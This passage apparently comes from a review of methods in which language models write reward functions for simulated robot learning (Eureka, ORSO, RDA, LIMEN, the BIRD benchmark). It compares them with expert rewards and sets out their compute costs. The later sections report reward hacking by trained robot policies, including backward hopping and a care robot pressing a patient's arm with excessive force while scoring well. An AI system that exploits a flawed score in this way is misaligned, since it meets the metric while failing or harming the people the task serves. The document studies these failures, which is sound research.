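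The comparison favoured the experts in one respect, because Ma and colleagues used PPO settings tuned to make the expert rewards work well. The Hungry-Thirsty experiments showed that a reward suited to one learner can do badly with another, so different settings might have helped Eureka.

The comparison favoured Eureka in another respect, because Eureka chose among hundreds of rewards using the same task score that was used to judge the final results. Each task had only one expert reward, and nobody knows how many drafts preceded it. The results therefore show that a long search can beat a finished expert reward, but not that GPT-4 would beat an expert who had the same number of training runs. Eureka's first-round rewards were worse than the experts' on average.

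On a selection of the two-handed tasks, Eureka did better when it started from the human experts' reward than when it started from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

### Shifting training towards promising rewards

Eureka finishes training on every working candidate, even one that is clearly failing. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *ORSO*, instead divide the training into short turns and give more turns to promising rewards. (This is Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, not the Zhang who developed CLN.)

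One method treats the choice among candidate rewards as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. Each candidate reward is an arm with its own policy. A pull trains that policy for about a hundredth of a normal run, and the payoff is the policy's task score. Unlike a slot machine, a policy changes as it trains, so its early scores can be misleading.

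The best of the five selection rules they tested is called D3RB. For each candidate $i$, it records the number of turns $n_i$, the average score $\bar u_i$ and a coefficient $d_i$, which estimates how far the candidate falls short of the best possible score. The next turn goes to the candidate with the smallest $d_i\sqrt{n_i}$. All coefficients start out equal, so the candidates initially get equal numbers of turns. After each turn, the program checks whether

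$$\bar u_i + \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{n_i}} + e_i \;<\; \max_j\big(\bar u_j - e_j\big)$$

where $e_i$ is a margin for chance that shrinks as turns accumulate. If the inequality holds, the candidate is doing worse than its coefficient allows, and the program doubles $d_i$.

Suppose there are two candidates and the program has doubled the weaker one's coefficient once. The other candidate then gets about four times as many turns, so the weaker one receives a fifth of the training. After another doubling, the weaker one gets one turn in 17.

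Once a candidate has trained for as long as a normal run, GPT-4 writes a new set of rewards. Half are revisions of the best one so far, and half are new attempts, in case the first set had no good ones.

### What the regret guarantee assumes

The regret of a candidate is the difference between the best possible task score and its policy's score, added up over its turns. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every candidate's regret is at most

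$$6\, d_*\sqrt{n_*+1} \;+\; 5c\,\sqrt{(n_*+1)\,\ln\frac{K \ln T}{\delta}}$$

Here $n_*$ is the number of turns the best candidate has had, $K$ is the number of candidates, $T$ is the total number of turns, $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $c$ is a constant. The coefficient $d_*$ is the best candidate's own regret divided by $\sqrt{n_*}$, or a fixed minimum if that is larger. Apart from the second term, which allows for chance, no candidate's regret can be much more than six times the best candidate's. If even the best candidate is poor, its regret is large and the bound is weak.

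The proof assumes that one candidate's total expected score is at least as high as every other candidate's after the same number of turns, and that its average score never falls. This assumption rules out a reward that starts slowly and later overtakes the others, which is the case Zhang and colleagues use to explain why greedy selection is risky. An earlier bound for D3RB does not need this assumption, but it grows with the square of the best candidate's largest coefficient so far.

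### Parity with experts, at less cost

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks with sets of 4, 8 or 16 candidate rewards. Each search had as much training as 5, 10 or 15 normal runs. Averaged over these three amounts of training, ORSO's policies performed about as well as those trained on expert rewards, and they did better with at least 10 runs' worth. With 15 runs' worth, they scored 56% higher than policies from a search that trained every candidate to the end.

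On some tasks, ORSO on one graphics processor reached the experts' level about as fast as the full-training search did on eight, which is the basis for the claim that ORSO uses up to eight times less compute. The times are estimated from how long one PPO iteration takes. As with Eureka, the PPO settings were chosen to suit the expert rewards.

Drafting more rewards raises the chance that at least one is good. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues fully trained policies on 96 rewards for Ant, with five seeds each. The average scores ranged from 0 to 10.24, with a median of about 5.2. Sixteen rewards scored above 9, and 15 scored below 1. If GPT-4 had drawn its rewards at random from these 96, a set of 4 would have included at least one of the top 16 about 52% of the time, a set of 8 about 78% and a set of 16 about 96%.

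The reward that ORSO selected for Ant in the main experiments contains a sign error. One term is supposed to keep the robot running straight, but it subtracts 1 when the robot faces straight ahead and almost nothing when it has turned. The term for running speed outweighs this mistake, since it adds 10 points at 5 metres per second.

### Judging videos as well as scores

A task score also misses faults in how a robot completes its task. In one HumanoidBench task, a simulated humanoid has to push a package to a target. Trained with a reward from Eureka, the robot learned to throw the package there instead. The simulator counts this as success, and Eureka's numerical feedback did not show the language model that anything was wrong.

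*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added a model that can interpret images. Its system, RDA, divides the instruction into subtasks, films each trained policy and has the model score every subtask. In one round, a humanoid that was supposed to push a package leaned its torso on it instead of using its hands. RDA then changed the reward so that pushing the package forward counted only while both hands touched it.

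Lee and colleagues measured success with the simulator's own check. They measured alignment by having another vision-language model rate how well videos of the robot matched the instruction.

| Reward | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, tabletop | Success, 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | Slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
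| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

RDA's advantage in alignment may be partly due to the evaluation. GPT-5 judged the videos during the search and GPT-4.1 judged the final ones, so both models may have missed the same faults.

### What a search costs

Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, report enough detail to calculate the full cost of a search. In their system, LIMEN, a language model writes two programs, one for the reward and one that decides what the policy can observe. One task requires a simulated Panda robot arm to follow a moving point to within 2 centimetres. The search tried 30 candidates, each with three seeds of 15 million steps:

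$$30 \times 3 \times 15 \text{ million} = 1.35 \text{ billion steps}$$

A learning curve for the final policy would show only 15 million steps, one-ninetieth of the search.

| Search | Policies trained | Steps per policy | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMEN, Panda arm | 90 | 15 million | 1.35 billion |
| LIMEN, Go1 four-legged robot | 90 | 25 million | 2.25 billion |
| RDA, one tabletop task | 20 | 50 million | 1 billion |
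| RDA, one humanoid task | 40 | 10 million | 400 million |

These searches are practical only because simulation is fast. LIMEN's robot searches took six to seven hours on a graphics processor, and the language model cost between $3 and $11 per search. A real arm running at 50 steps per second would need more than ten months to take 1.35 billion steps.

The search also overestimated the success rates of its best candidates. The best candidate for the Panda arm succeeded 67% of the time during the search, but 45% when Jaswal and colleagues retrained it with ten new seeds. The success rate of the best candidate for the Go1 fell from 55% to 48%.

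On the Panda task, LIMEN did better when it wrote only the reward, with 70% success. But on the hardest of three grid-world tasks, writing only the reward gave 1% success, while writing both the reward and observation programs gave 85%. Rewriting the reward helps little when the policy's observations are the main obstacle.

### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these studies used its own tasks, learners and language models, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods in a common program, and compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, usually for a million steps each.

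In one round of Eureka, Claude wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that has to press a button. All eight passed the checks for coding errors, but after training, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never succeeded.

REvolve was the strongest method on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did better on HumanoidBench. REvolve keeps several populations of rewards and changes and combines them, whereas Eureka revises only the best reward. The original version of REvolve ranks rewards by people's preferences between videos, but the comparison used an automatic version that ranks them by score. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. One of them, CARD, trained only four policies per search and used a tenth of the steps. It did worse, but by less than that reduction would suggest.

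The researchers also tested 30 design choices by adding each one to existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the policy from the point in training when it earned the most of its own reward, instead of the final policy
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four exchanges instead of fewer

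If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% confidence intervals would show fewer than one false improvement on average, so most of these four improvements are probably real. Many of the choices that made no clear difference were the researchers' own ideas, such as asking for fewer rewards in later rounds.

They then added five simple choices to RDA, and it outperformed every published method except REvolve. A version that ranks rewards with the environment's own reward instead of videos also outperformed REvolve. Both results held on tasks not used in development.

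Further rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. They did not make the rewards more similar to the hand-written ones, and greater similarity did not lead to better policies. On the Meta-World tasks, most methods' rewards were similar to the hand-written ones from the start, with a correlation of about 0.92 after removing potential-based shaping. Ma and colleagues had found only weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and the experts', but they did not remove shaping, which may explain part of the difference.

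### Do generated rewards beat expert ones?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states that generated rewards "typically far surpass human-written ones", whereas ORSO only matched expert rewards on average. The paper mainly compares generated rewards with each other, so the statement summarises earlier work such as Eureka.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the search. Eureka trained up to 400 policies per task, while ORSO's average includes searches with only five runs' worth of training. With ten runs' worth, ORSO also did better than the experts. Two of its six tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, are simple and leave little room for improvement.

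The expert rewards also differ in quality. Those in Isaac Gym come with PPO settings that suit them. Lee and colleagues trained all their policies with a different algorithm, SAC, and the expert rewards for HumanoidBench almost always failed. A generated reward can far outperform such expert rewards without being especially good.

The evidence suggests that a language model given dozens of training runs usually finds a reward that scores at least as well as the published expert reward. The advantage is large mainly on difficult tasks where the expert reward works poorly. No study has given human experts the same number of runs.

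### High scores and harmful movement

All these comparisons depend on scores, which can be misleading. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the robot had completed its task and, for most clips, whether it had moved as they expected. Their completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark's score on Meta-World (rank correlation 0.78) but poorly on HumanoidBench (0.26).

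In HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 clips earned more than 75% of the success threshold on the environment's reward, and the raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine. Robots that were supposed to walk or crawl flailed their limbs instead. In Assistax, which simulates robots that care for patients, one robot scored well on the environment's reward for scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

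The hand-written rewards that came with the environments were partly at fault. The researchers wrote simple programs that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The reward for walking depends on posture, speed and effort, but not on whether the robot takes steps. If a search ranks candidates by a hand-written reward that can be hacked, it will favour candidates that exploit it.

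Judging videos automatically does not fully solve this problem. A camera doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing, and the vision-language model's ratings were furthest from the benchmark score on the highest-scoring policies. The human raters agreed less about natural movement than about completion. There were only two of them, both involved in the research, so the study can't establish how common such behaviour is. But the backward hopping and the force on the patient's arm are clear failures regardless of the average rating.

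Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's numerical feedback with comments that people wrote in plain language about how a humanoid ran. The resulting humanoid was slower, with a speed of 5.58 compared with 7.53, but 15 of 20 people preferred its gait.

### Knowledge, steps, variation and failures

People supplied the task description, the simulator's code and, for every method except RDA, a score for ranking rewards. BIRD's developers found inaccurate task descriptions and camera angles that hid the outcome, and had to correct both by hand.

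Among the searches with reported step counts, CARD used the fewest steps, about 4 million per task, and LIMEN used the most, 2.25 billion for its four-legged robot. Developing a search method takes additional steps. BIRD's developers used about 7 billion in total to try 24 versions of RDA on four tasks.

Results vary from one reward, training run or whole search to the next. ORSO's tests used three seeds per setting and BIRD's used five or ten, while Jaswal and colleagues based their main results on one search per task.

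Generated rewards can win despite coding mistakes. Their terms can also work against each other. In a basketball task, for example, RDA's reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.
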